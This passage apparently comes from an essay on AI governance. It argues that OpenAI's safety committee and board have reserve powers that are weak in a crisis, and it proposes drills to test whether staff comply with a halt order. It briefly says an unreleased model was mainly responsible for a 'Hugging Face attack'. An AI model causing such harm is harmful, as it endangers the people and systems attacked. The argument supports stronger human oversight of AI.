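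OpenAI's safety committee is harder to defend as a body meant to act only in a crisis. The Hugging Face attack was a crisis, and the committee's confirmed power to halt public releases did not cover the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. The nonprofit board used its emergency power in 2023, but its decision lasted only five days.

A drill would be a much safer way to find out whether a reserve power works than an actual emergency. OpenAI could let its safety committee order a halt through the company's new control system on a day the committee chooses, then record how long staff take to comply and whether anyone calls the chief executive first.
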